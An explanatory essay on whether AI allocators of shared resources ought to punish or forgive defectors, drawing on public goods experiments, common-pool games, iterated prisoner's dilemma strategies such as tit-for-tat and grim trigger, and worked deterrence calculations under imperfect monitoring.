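# Should AI systems that allocate shared resources punish defectors or forgive them?

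## The allocator's choice and the games used to study it

An AI system that distributes a shared resource, such as money, water, computing time or benefits, must decide how to treat recipients who take without giving back. It can cut them off permanently or temporarily, give them less, or keep giving them the same share. Economists and biologists have long studied this choice in people, mostly through small games played for real money, and AI researchers have more recently put software in the allocator's role.

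In one such game, four recipients each get 50 units from a common pool of 200. Each keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40 percent and goes back into the pool, up to a ceiling of 200. If all four return 36 and keep 14, the pool refills (4 × 36 × 1.4 is just over 200). If three return 36 and the fourth returns nothing, the pool recovers only to about 151, and the fourth recipient has 50 units while the others have 14 each. The system must then set the next round's shares. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system in this role on groups of people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. The pool, growth rate and ceiling used here are theirs, but the four recipients' choices are only an illustration.

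The *allocator* is the person, institution or AI system that decides how much each recipient gets. A *defector* is a recipient who takes from the shared resource and contributes less than the rule or norm asks, for whatever reason. The definition includes every reason because an allocator often sees only what a recipient gave back, and so can't tell whether the recipient was unable or unwilling to give more. *Punishment* means making a recipient worse off because of a past defection, by a fine, a smaller share or exclusion. *Forgiveness* means restoring a defector's normal share, at once or after a limited penalty, without full repayment. An allocator that gives a defector nothing for two rounds and then restores the normal share has both punished and forgiven the defector.

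### What the allocator has to set

The choice to punish or forgive involves at least five settings: what counts as defection, how severe the response is, how long it lasts, whether it becomes more severe with repeated defections, and how a recipient is reinstated.

A recipient who returns nothing is easy to identify as a defector. But with 40 percent growth, a full pool shrinks whenever the group returns less than 1/1.4, or about 71 percent, of what it received. A recipient who returns 60 percent is therefore also living partly off the others, though more slowly, and a rule that counts only zero returns as defection would miss this person. Defection is harder to judge in real cases. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, has about 150 researchers sharing its GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and at any moment they want two to three times as many as it has. Ai2's October 2026 post *Impactful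 scheduling for GPU clusters* describes researchers who "squatted" on GPUs with jobs that did nothing. That is defection by the norms of a shared cluster, but they did it because they could not otherwise start a debugging job quickly enough when a problem came up. Ai2 eventually addressed this with a new rule, under which managers divide budgets of GPU time among projects and researchers in advance.

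Severity can come down to a single number. In the simplest rules that Koster and colleagues tried, each share is a weighted mix of an equal split and a split in proportion to what each recipient returned in the previous round:

share = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (own return ÷ everyone's return)

For the 151 units in the example, the weight *w* makes this difference:

| Rule | Share of the recipient who gave nothing | Share of each of the others |
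|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 18.9 | 44.1 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 0 | 50.4 |

Giving a player a very small share has the same effect as excluding them. Players in this experiment could return only whole units, so anyone who got less than one unit could not return anything.

In the example, exclusion must last at least three rounds to make defection unprofitable. The fourth recipient kept 50 units where compliance would have left 14, a gain of 36. If shares then go back to 50, the recipient loses 14 units in each round of exclusion, which adds up to 28 after two rounds and 42 after three. This assumes that the allocator catches every defection and that the game goes on; a recipient who expects it to end soon has less to lose. The longest penalty is the *grim trigger*, a rule that answers one defection with permanent non-cooperation. Koster and colleagues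 point out that the proportional rule amounts to a grim trigger, because a recipient who returns nothing gets nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and so stays out for good.

The proportional rule depends only on the last round, so a recipient's earlier record does not change the penalty for a lapse. An allocator that punishes repeat defectors more heavily must keep records, and a *false positive* (treating a recipient who complied as a defector) then also increases that recipient's next penalty.

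An allocator can readmit excluded recipients automatically after a set number of rounds, or make readmission depend on partial repayment or on the state of the pool. If recipients must contribute before they are readmitted, those without outside means cannot return. The size of the share they receive on return also matters. In simulations, Koster and colleagues found that readmitted players with negligible shares could not properly take part, and their best simple rule evened out the shares only when the pool was almost full.

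### The public goods game and the common pool

Many of the best-known experiments on punishing defectors use a game without an allocator. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each of four players 20 tokens per round. A player could keep a token or put it into a joint project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributed *g* tokens earned 20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*, where *G* was the group's total contribution.

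A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to a player who contributes it, so keeping it is better by 0.6 whatever the others do. But a contributed token pays out 1.6 across the group, so the group loses 0.6 each time a player keeps one. Each player earns 32 if everybody contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps all 20 tokens and the other three contribute fully, the free rider earns 44, the others earn 24 each, and the group's total falls from 128 to 116.

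Every round of this game starts afresh with 20 new tokens. A common pool carries its history forward:

new pool = old pool − shares paid out + 1.4 × returns, up to a ceiling of 200

Suppose the allocator in the opening example keeps splitting the pool equally, three recipients keep returning 72 percent of their shares, and the fourth keeps returning nothing. The pool shrinks from 200 to 151, 114, 86 and on towards zero, from which it cannot recover. If the allocator excludes the fourth recipient after the first round, the other three get about 50 each and return about 36 each, which keeps the pool at a little over 151.

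Fisheries and forests are textbook common-pool resources. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* defines such a resource by two features: one person's use leaves less for the rest, and access is difficult to control. A resource is easier to protect when an allocator controls access, because recipients can take only what they are given and the allocator can exclude anyone by setting their next share to zero.

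How much exclusion harms the other recipients depends on how the resource grows. In Koster and colleagues' game, growth depends only on the amount returned. Once the pool is full again, three recipients who return 72 percent can sustain it as well as four, and they keep the same 56 units between them, so only the excluded recipient loses. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) models a pool whose ceiling depends on the number of contributors multiplied by the fraction of the group that contributes. When one of four stops contributing, that ceiling falls to nine sixteenths of its previous level (3 × ¾ against 4 × 1). Permanent exclusion would make the drop permanent and leave the remaining three worse off.

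### Peers, authorities and allocators

In the second half of each round of Fehr and Gächter's punishment game, the players see what everyone contributed and can fine one another. This is *peer punishment*, which group members impose on each other, usually at a cost to themselves. Each punishment point takes 10 percent off the target's earnings for the round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Three points against the free rider with 44 tokens leave 30.8, just under the 32 that contributing would have earned. A lone punisher pays 4 tokens for this, while three players who assign one point each pay 1 apiece. Either way, no other player receives the 13.2 tokens the free rider loses, so a player who cared only about money would leave the punishing to someone else. Some players also engage in *antisocial punishment*, which means punishing people who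 contributed as much as they did or more.

In *central punishment*, one authority punishes on behalf of the group. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* describes a version that members pay for through a kind of tax, as with the police. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* lists the advantages of central punishment: targets cannot retaliate, punishers need not coordinate, and different ideas of a proper contribution do not conflict. The evidence that it works better is mixed. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peers' penalties raised cooperation more than an authority's did, and other work in which the authority's penalties raised it more when the group had elected the authority.

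An AI allocator is a central punisher that also holds the resource, so it loses nothing by withholding a share. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, would not call this punishment. They reserve the word for acts that cost the punisher something, at least for a time, but acknowledge that other researchers include the withholding of benefits. The wider usage fits allocators better, since the recipient is worse off either way. Still, Raihani and Bshary report a meta-analysis in which cutting someone's payoff promoted cooperation more when the person who did it had to pay. They suspect that targets consider the punisher's motive and cooperate less when they see a rival trying to get ahead. Results from games in which punishers pay to impose fines may therefore overstate what an allocator's free penalty achieves, unless recipients believe the software has nothing to gain.

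A withheld share also stays available, whereas the fines in Fehr and Gächter's game destroy value. Under the proportional rule, each of the three contributors gets 50.4 units instead of 37.8. The group therefore loses little from punishment, and the other recipients have a reason to welcome an exclusion even when the allocator has picked the wrong person.

The biggest difference is that a player fined in the public goods game gets 20 new tokens in the following round and can reform at once, while a recipient denied a share has nothing to give back. The allocator therefore learns nothing about whether that recipient would have given. The result can be a *poverty trap*, in which a recipient gets too little to contribute and so keeps getting too little. Oin and colleagues build this trap into their model. Participants need a stock of at least one unit for each pool they belong to, and below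 that they cannot cooperate even if cooperation would benefit them.

### Deterrence and incapacitation

An allocator can punish for two different purposes. *Deterrence* prevents defection by making potential defectors expect a penalty. *Incapacitation* protects the resource by keeping it from defectors, whether or not their behaviour changes.

Raihani and Bshary further divide deterrence into special deterrence, which aims at the offender, and general deterrence, which aims at everyone who might be tempted. General deterrence requires others to see how the offender is treated. Players in the experiments of Koster and colleagues could see this because a table on the screen listed what each of the four received. Fehr and Gächter's players learned only the total punishment they had received and the points they had assigned.

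Deterrence also works only if defectors are reasonably likely to be caught. The free rider in the public goods game gains 12 tokens (44 against 32). If the authority catches one free rider in ten, the fine must exceed 120 tokens, nearly three times what the free rider earned, before a player who cares only about tokens is better off contributing. Incapacitation can work at a low catch rate because each defector the allocator catches stops drawing on the pool, however many others escape. Shavell (2015) makes this argument about crime and imprisonment in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, concluding that when catching offenders is expensive, incapacitation may be the better policy even towards people whom a threat could have deterred.

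Incapacitation depends on a prediction, though. If the allocator withholds 37.8 units from a recipient who would have returned nothing, the pool is better off by that amount. If the recipient would have returned 72 percent, that return would have grown to about 38 units, so the pool gains nothing and the recipient loses the 10.6 units they would have kept. Deterrence and incapacitation also call for penalties of different lengths. A deterrent penalty can end once it has cancelled the gain from defecting, which takes three rounds in the example. An incapacitating penalty should last until the recipient is likely to contribute again, but a recipient with no share cannot show that they would.

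### AI systems that allocate

Learned planners come closest to the opening example. Their designers train them by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. Oin and colleagues' planner divides many overlapping pools in simulation, while Koster and colleagues tested theirs with human players. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work, judged it largely proof of concept, and warned that such mechanisms are not ready for real use, least of all in matters like the redistribution of wealth.

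Agents built on language models can manage budgets, though the recipients may be parts of a single job. In *ZEBRA* (2026), a language model estimates how much each of four phases of a task would gain from more spending, and the system then splits a fixed sum, sometimes as small as ten cents, among them before the work starts. Because the recipients are phases of one task, they cannot defect as separate agents could. Models are also inconsistent at allocating budgets. *AllocBench* (2026) tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI waited for a type of task to recur before committing budget to it. All four waited more than 70 percent of the time in an abstract version, but none waited more than 12 percent of the time when the same choice concerned software tools.

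Automated benefit systems often leave officials to decide how much each person receives. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review. The model influences whom officials examine for a possible breach of the rules, but the department says staff will make all the decisions.

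## What game theory predicts about punishing and forgiving

Game theorists study punishment and forgiveness mostly through the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward (R = 3 points). If both defect, each earns the punishment (P = 1). If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff (T = 5) and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Defecting therefore earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 point more against a defector. Players who meet only once and care only about their own points will both defect, and each will earn 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

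### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

Players who will meet again can answer today's defection tomorrow. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. Against a player who uses the grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A defector earns 5 once and then 1 per round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

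so an even chance of another round is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this probability the "shadow of the future". It can equally stand for impatience, with a point in the next round worth only δ of a point now.

The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. An allocator that pays a grant in a fixed number of instalments has the same problem, because threatening to exclude a recipient has no effect once the last instalment has been paid.

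Repetition also makes cooperation possible but not certain. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Two grim players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but so are two players who always defect. By the folk theorem, for any fraction from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other that fraction of the time. The case for a particular rule therefore needs another basis, such as how well the rule copes with mistakes.

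### Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat

A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. Someone who defects once against them and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3). The threat deters this if 3δ is at least 2, which means δ must be at least 0.67. The penalty is milder than the grim trigger's, so it deters only players who care more about the future.

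*Generous tit-for-tat* copies the other side's last move but forgives a defection with a fixed probability. If that probability is too high, the other side can exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual value:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each term limits one kind of exploitation. A player who defects occasionally gains 2 points each time and loses 3 with probability 1 − q, so defecting doesn't profit them if q is at most 1/3. A player who always defects earns 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, and averages no more than 3 if q is at most 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so with these payoffs the rule forgives one defection in three. The formula doesn't discount future payoffs. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the limit falls to about 0.30.

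Forgiveness becomes valuable once players make mistakes. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does much worse as soon as there is any noise at all, however little, and that some unconditional generosity repairs this without inviting exploitation. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other copies the defection, while the first copies the earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each earns 5 and 0 alternately. A second mistake either restores cooperation or locks both into defection until a third mistake releases them. If mistaken defections and mistaken cooperations are equally common, the pair spends equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player averages

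(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

Making the errors rarer lengthens each phase but doesn't change the average. The general formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives the same 2.25, and the average falls towards 1 as mistaken defections increasingly outnumber mistaken cooperations. Allocators are probably closer to this second case, since a record system is more likely to lose a real contribution than to record a false one.

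Two grim players do worse still. If each move goes wrong 1 percent of the time, they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then never again. Two players who forgive one defection in three soon return to cooperating, and they average about 2.97 at the same error rate.

| Rule | Answer to one defection | Smallest δ at which it deters | Long-run average with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Permanent defection | 0.5 | About 1 |
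| Tit-for-tat | One defection | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 1 in 4 | One defection, three times in four | 0.89 | Close to 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 1 in 3 | One defection, two times in three | 1 (no impatience at all) | Close to 3 |

Grim trigger can deter the least patient players, but errors damage it most. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves a more general result about recovery for strategies that sustain full cooperation and leave the other side no reason to deviate. If both players use such strategies and each has some chance of cooperating after any defection, the game can settle only into mutual cooperation. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat lack that guarantee.

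Forgiving strategies may still need stricter ones to spread first. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe an earlier simulation in which 100 strategies competed and the better-scoring ones spread. A strategy close to permanent defection spread first, and then a near-copy of tit-for-tat displaced it. Much later, a strategy that forgave about one defection in three displaced everything else. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that in a simpler version with three strategies, generous players can eliminate both rivals if their forgiveness stays below a limit. Forgiving strategies don't always take over. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated players who take turns and make errors. Some populations settled on a cooperative mix led by a forgiving strategy, while others got stuck in permanent defection or the grim trigger.

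None of these rules applies unchanged to an allocator. A player under punishment can win back a tit-for-tat partner by cooperating, but an excluded recipient cannot regain its share this way. An allocator that copied each recipient's last move would therefore end up playing the grim trigger, as the proportional rule does. To avoid this, an allocator's rule must provide explicitly for forgiveness, through a fixed end date for exclusion or some chance of readmission in every round.

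### Axelrod's tournaments and their re-analysis

Much of tit-for-tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People sent in programs, and every program played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63 programs. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily see what it is doing.

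*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore the program it is playing. It won on total points by doing fairly well against nearly everyone, so its success depends on who else takes part. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code to run again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the replays, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of escaping from mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 turns, it also checks whether the other program is behaving randomly or defecting most of the time, and if so, it starts defecting.

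When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 percent of moves at random, cooperation among the original entries fell from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program ranked tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They warn that adding noise is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have built in some error correction if they had known about it. In a tournament without noise that also included entries from a later tournament, generous tit-for-tat came third and tit-for-tat fourth, with nearly equal averages of 2.819 and 2.812.

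Their largest noiseless tournament had 272 strategies, and tit-for-tat did not make the top 16. Researchers had trained most of the leaders by machine learning, but two hand-written strategies are relevant to allocation. Omega tit-for-tat, which came third, cooperates to break a deadlock but defects permanently against an opponent that seems to be acting at random. Gradual, which came ninth and fourteenth in two versions, punishes each further defection with a longer run of defections and then cooperates for two rounds. An allocator could similarly exclude defectors for longer after each offence but always readmit them.

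In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) analysed 195 strategies across 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well everywhere. They recommend retaliating readily in short matches and being generous where there is noise. An earlier experiment, revisited in *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022), found that people who play under noise tend to choose strategies from the tit-for-tat family. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that players need to forgive more when they are in several repeated games at once and one game affects another.

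An allocator isn't trying to outscore anyone, so a strategy's exact rank in these tournaments is weak evidence about how to share a resource. The evidence that generosity helps under noise is stronger, because it comes from both the algebra and tournaments with very different entrants.

### How long an exclusion has to last

The penalty in the prisoner's dilemma is a lost round of cooperation, whereas an allocator can choose how long to withhold a share. In an illustrative example with the opening pool's 40 percent growth rate, a recipient gets 50 units each round. A recipient who complies keeps 14.3 and returns 35.7, which grows back to 50. To the recipient, a unit in the next round is worth 0.95 of a unit now. A defector keeps all 50, gets nothing for *k* rounds, and then returns to good standing.

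Let *V* be the value of good standing, meaning everything a compliant recipient can expect from now on, with later rounds discounted. If the allocator never makes a mistake, *V* = 14.3/(1 − 0.95), or about 286. The two options are then worth:

- comply: 14.3 + 0.95 × *V*
- defect: 50 + 0.95^(*k*+1) × *V*

Complying is at least as good when the gain from defecting is no larger than the value of the rounds lost:

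35.7 ≤ 0.95 × (1 − 0.95^*k*) × *V*

The right-hand side is 13.6 for one round of exclusion, 26.5 for two and 38.7 for three. So three rounds are enough, as in the simpler calculation without discounting. Permanent exclusion would raise it to 271, more than seven times what deterrence requires.

An allocator could also imitate generous tit-for-tat by giving an excluded recipient a fixed chance of readmission each round. The one-in-three chance from the prisoner's dilemma would be too lenient here, because the expected loss would be only about 25 units. The chance has to be just under one in four, so that exclusion lasts about three rounds on average, the same as the fixed term.

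Now suppose the allocator still catches every defector but also wrongly excludes 5 percent of compliant recipients each round. This weakens deterrence in two ways. Good standing is worth less, because recipients can lose it even when they comply. Complying also prevents exclusion only 95 percent of the time, which multiplies the right-hand side by another 0.95. With three rounds of exclusion, *V* falls to about 252 and the right-hand side to 32.4, which is less than the 35.7 a defector gains. With four rounds, the right-hand side is 40.7, so the shortest exclusion that deters is now four rounds.

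Compliant recipients still spend a sixth of their time excluded, because they average 20 rounds in good standing before each four-round exclusion. Permanent exclusion would also deter defection, but after 50 rounds the allocator would have shut out 92 percent of the recipients who had always complied.

### Missed defections and imperfect monitoring

Allocators also miss defections. Gary Becker, an economist, argued in 1968 that what deters an offender is the probability of punishment together with its size, so an authority can save money on detection by catching fewer offenders and punishing them harder. In the example, let *d* be the share of defections the allocator catches and *f* the share of compliant recipients it wrongly excludes each round. The condition for deterrence becomes

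1 − 0.95^*k* ≥ 0.132/(*d* − 3.5*f*)

which gives these minimum exclusions:

| Defections caught | No false positives | 5 percent false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 50 percent | 6 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 25 percent | 15 rounds | No length is enough |
| 12.5 percent | No length is enough | No length is enough |

Becker's trade of harsher penalties for less detection works up to a point. Six rounds of exclusion make up for catching only half of the defectors, but exclusion can never take away more than the recipient's future shares are worth. Even permanent exclusion cannot deter defection if the allocator catches fewer than about 13 percent of defections, assuming no false positives. With 5 percent false positives, the allocator must catch at least 31 percent. Where 11 rounds do deter, compliant recipients spend more than a third of their time excluded. These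 mistaken punishments make long penalties a worse substitute for good monitoring than they first appear.

Because of the factor of 3.5 in the formula, cutting the false positive rate by one percentage point in this example deters defection as much as raising the detection rate by 3.5 points. This matters when an operator decides where to spend money.

Some allocators can see only the state of the resource. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem in a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but no firm can see what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or only that demand was weak. In the model, whenever the price falls below a set trigger, all firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

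In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms go through with them because no firm gains by holding back output while the others compete. If they all started ignoring low prices, each could overproduce without consequences, so in this model punishing on evidence that everyone knows to be misleading is part of what deters cheating.

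A water allocator that can measure the reservoir but not each farm's use has a similar problem, because it cannot distinguish drought from overuse. If it cuts everyone's share when the level falls, it will sometimes punish a group in which nobody defected. The model gives a reason to make such cuts temporary, but also a reason to keep them. Meters on individual farms would let the allocator penalize only those that overused water, which Green and Porter's firms cannot do with their defectors.

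Green and Porter mention another way to reduce punishment. A cartel that wants the highest profits over time accepts somewhat less than the full monopoly profit in normal periods, because fewer and shorter price wars are enough to deter cheating when the temptation is smaller. An allocator could likewise ask for a smaller return. If compliance in the example meant returning 30 units instead of 35.7, two rounds of exclusion would be enough to deter defection. But 30 units grow back to only 42, so the pool would shrink unless it had another source of income.

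### The commitment problem

A threat of exclusion can deter defection, but the allocator has to carry it out after the defection has happened. Suppose a recipient in the example has defected once and would comply from now on. This person would lose 43 units from three rounds of exclusion, and the pool would gain nothing, since each share of 50 would have come back as 50. At that point, restoring the share at once is better. But if recipients expect this, they can keep an extra 35.7 units whenever they like.

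Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. After a single defection by a tit-for-tat partner, a player who retaliates starts an alternation of 5 and 0, while one who lets it pass returns to 3 per round. Tit-for-tat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3, but letting a defection pass is better whenever δ is above 2/3. So almost every player patient enough for the threat to work would do better not to carry it out. Tit-for-tat is therefore generally not *subgame perfect*: the two players' strategies do not remain best replies to each other after every possible history. Two grim strategies are subgame perfect, because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both expect defection. But both players would gain by agreeing to start afresh, so their threat isn't very convincing.

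Pardoning defectors weakens deterrence in the same way as failing to catch them. If recipients expect the allocator to pardon half of the defectors it catches, the shortest exclusion that deters defection rises from three rounds to six. A three-round exclusion is enough only if the allocator pardons fewer than 8 percent of those it catches.

An allocator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing a limited penalty in advance. Suppose it announces that a defector will receive nothing for four rounds and then a full share again. Expecting to be forgiven after four rounds doesn't weaken deterrence, because the penalty's length was chosen with the return to a full share in mind. The operator also has less reason to break its word. Under a permanent ban, it would have to keep refusing people who might for years have been ready to contribute, whereas a four-round penalty ends before the operator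 has much to gain by cutting it short.

Software makes such a promise easier to keep because it can apply the published rule without reconsidering every case. The promise still depends on the people who can change the software or override its decisions. If the rule allows no exceptions, the software will also carry out mistaken decisions in full.

An appeal process need not undermine the threat of punishment if it decides only whether a defection took place and leaves forgiveness to the penalty's published end date. Clearing a recipient who complied strengthens deterrence because it lowers the false positive rate, while pardoning one who defected weakens it. The process therefore has to tell the two groups apart, because if defectors often win their appeals, the share of defections that leads to a penalty falls too.

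### What the models assume away

All these calculations assume that a recipient could have complied. Someone whose harvest failed has nothing to return, however long the exclusion. If bad luck leaves 5 percent of willing recipients unable to comply in any round and the allocator treats them as defectors, the effect on deterrence is the same as that of a 5 percent false positive rate, even if the records are accurate. If the bad luck lasts, exclusion makes the recipient's situation worse, and readmission after four rounds only leads to another default.

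Need can also change how much people value the future. The example assumes that everyone values the next round at 0.95 of this one. If a recipient values it at less than about 0.71, the gain from defecting exceeds the loss from even certain and permanent exclusion. People who urgently need money or water today may well value the future this little, and a longer penalty would then do the most harm to the recipients it is least able to deter.

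The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as defection, which in the example is anything below 35.7 units. Real recipients may think 25 is fair in a bad year. Or, like the Ai2 researchers who held on to idle GPUs, they may think the rule leaves them no sensible way to do their work. Two tit-for-tat players who disagree about what contribution is fair can fall into the same cycle as two players who make errors, each believing their own retaliation is justified. Random forgiveness may interrupt that cycle for a round, but the disagreement will start it again.

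Finally, many people don't calculate like this. The theory predicts defection from the first round in any game with a known end, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games behave much the same whether or not they know when the game will end, except in the last few rounds. A recipient who returns a fair share out of habit doesn't need a threat, and one who has never read the rule won't respond if the exclusion is lengthened from three rounds to four.

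## Experiments in which people punish each other

If players of the public goods game cared only about their own tokens, the option to fine one another would change nothing. Fehr and Gächter tested this on 112 students. Each student played ten rounds with fines and ten without, and everyone knew which round was the last. Some students stayed in the same group of four. The others joined a new, randomly drawn group every round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting if a free rider they had fined contributed more later. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

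| Groups | Fines possible | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5 percent of the players in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens. Without fines, 53 percent of the same players gave nothing. In the reshuffled groups, contributions in the last round with fines ranged from 0 to 20 tokens, and only 14 percent of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. Fixed groups probably did better because their members could settle on a common standard.

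Fehr and Gächter also ran a stricter version in which no two students met more than once, and contributions did not differ significantly. People evidently fine free riders even when they have nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed only 2 francs. On a seven-point scale, the median anger was 6 if the others in the group had given 14 to 18 francs, but 4 if they had given 3 to 7. In a 2002 article, they called such fines "altruistic punishment" because a reformed free rider's later partners benefit. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, keep the term but doubt that the motive is altruistic, since punishers seem to want to hurt cheaters more than to help the group.

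Players were fined more the further their contribution fell below the others' average. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that round's earnings. Fined players contributed more in the next round in 89 percent of cases in fixed groups and 78 percent in reshuffled groups. A penalty that lasts one round can therefore reform many defectors, at least when they still have something to contribute, which an excluded recipient does not.

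### Punishment of contributors in 16 cities

Researchers had done most of the early experiments in the United States and Western Europe. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without fines and ten with them. Players paid 1 token for every 3 tokens they fined someone, and never learned who had fined them. A fine counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

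| City | Average contribution without fines | With fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
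| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of them the increase was only weakly statistically significant. Fines made no significant difference in the other five. The bottom seven cities in the table are all among the eight with the most antisocial punishment. The eighth is Seoul, where fines still raised contributions by 6.8 tokens.

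People fined free riders about as harshly in every city, but how often they fined contributors varied greatly, and in some cities contributors fared as badly as free riders. Where this antisocial punishment was common, free riders also responded less to fines. One likely reason is that contributing more did little to protect them from the next fine.

Antisocial punishment may also be partly a symptom of poor cooperation. In the cities where it later became common, people contributed less from the first round with fines, before anyone had been fined. Herrmann and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions and still found that each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower per player in later rounds, or 1.3 lower when they compared groups within the same city.

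The study used two national indicators to explain the differences between cities. The first, civic norms, came from survey answers about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can ever be justified. The second, the rule of law, combined measures of confidence in the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries that scored low on either indicator. Free riders received harsher fines in countries with strong civic norms, but the rule of law had no significant link with those fines.

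The significance levels make this part of the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation treated every group of four as independent, although there were only 15 countries, each with a single score on each indicator. Students in one city may also differ from the rest of their country. However, a 2013 meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange, covering 83 studies in 18 societies, found a similar pattern, with punishment raising cooperation more in societies where people trust one another more.

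### Why people punish contributors

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial punishment is mainly motivated by revenge. On their account, free riders know that high contributors are the most likely to have fined them, so they punish high contributors in the next round. In the combined data from all 16 cities, players who had just been fined did punish antisocially more often.

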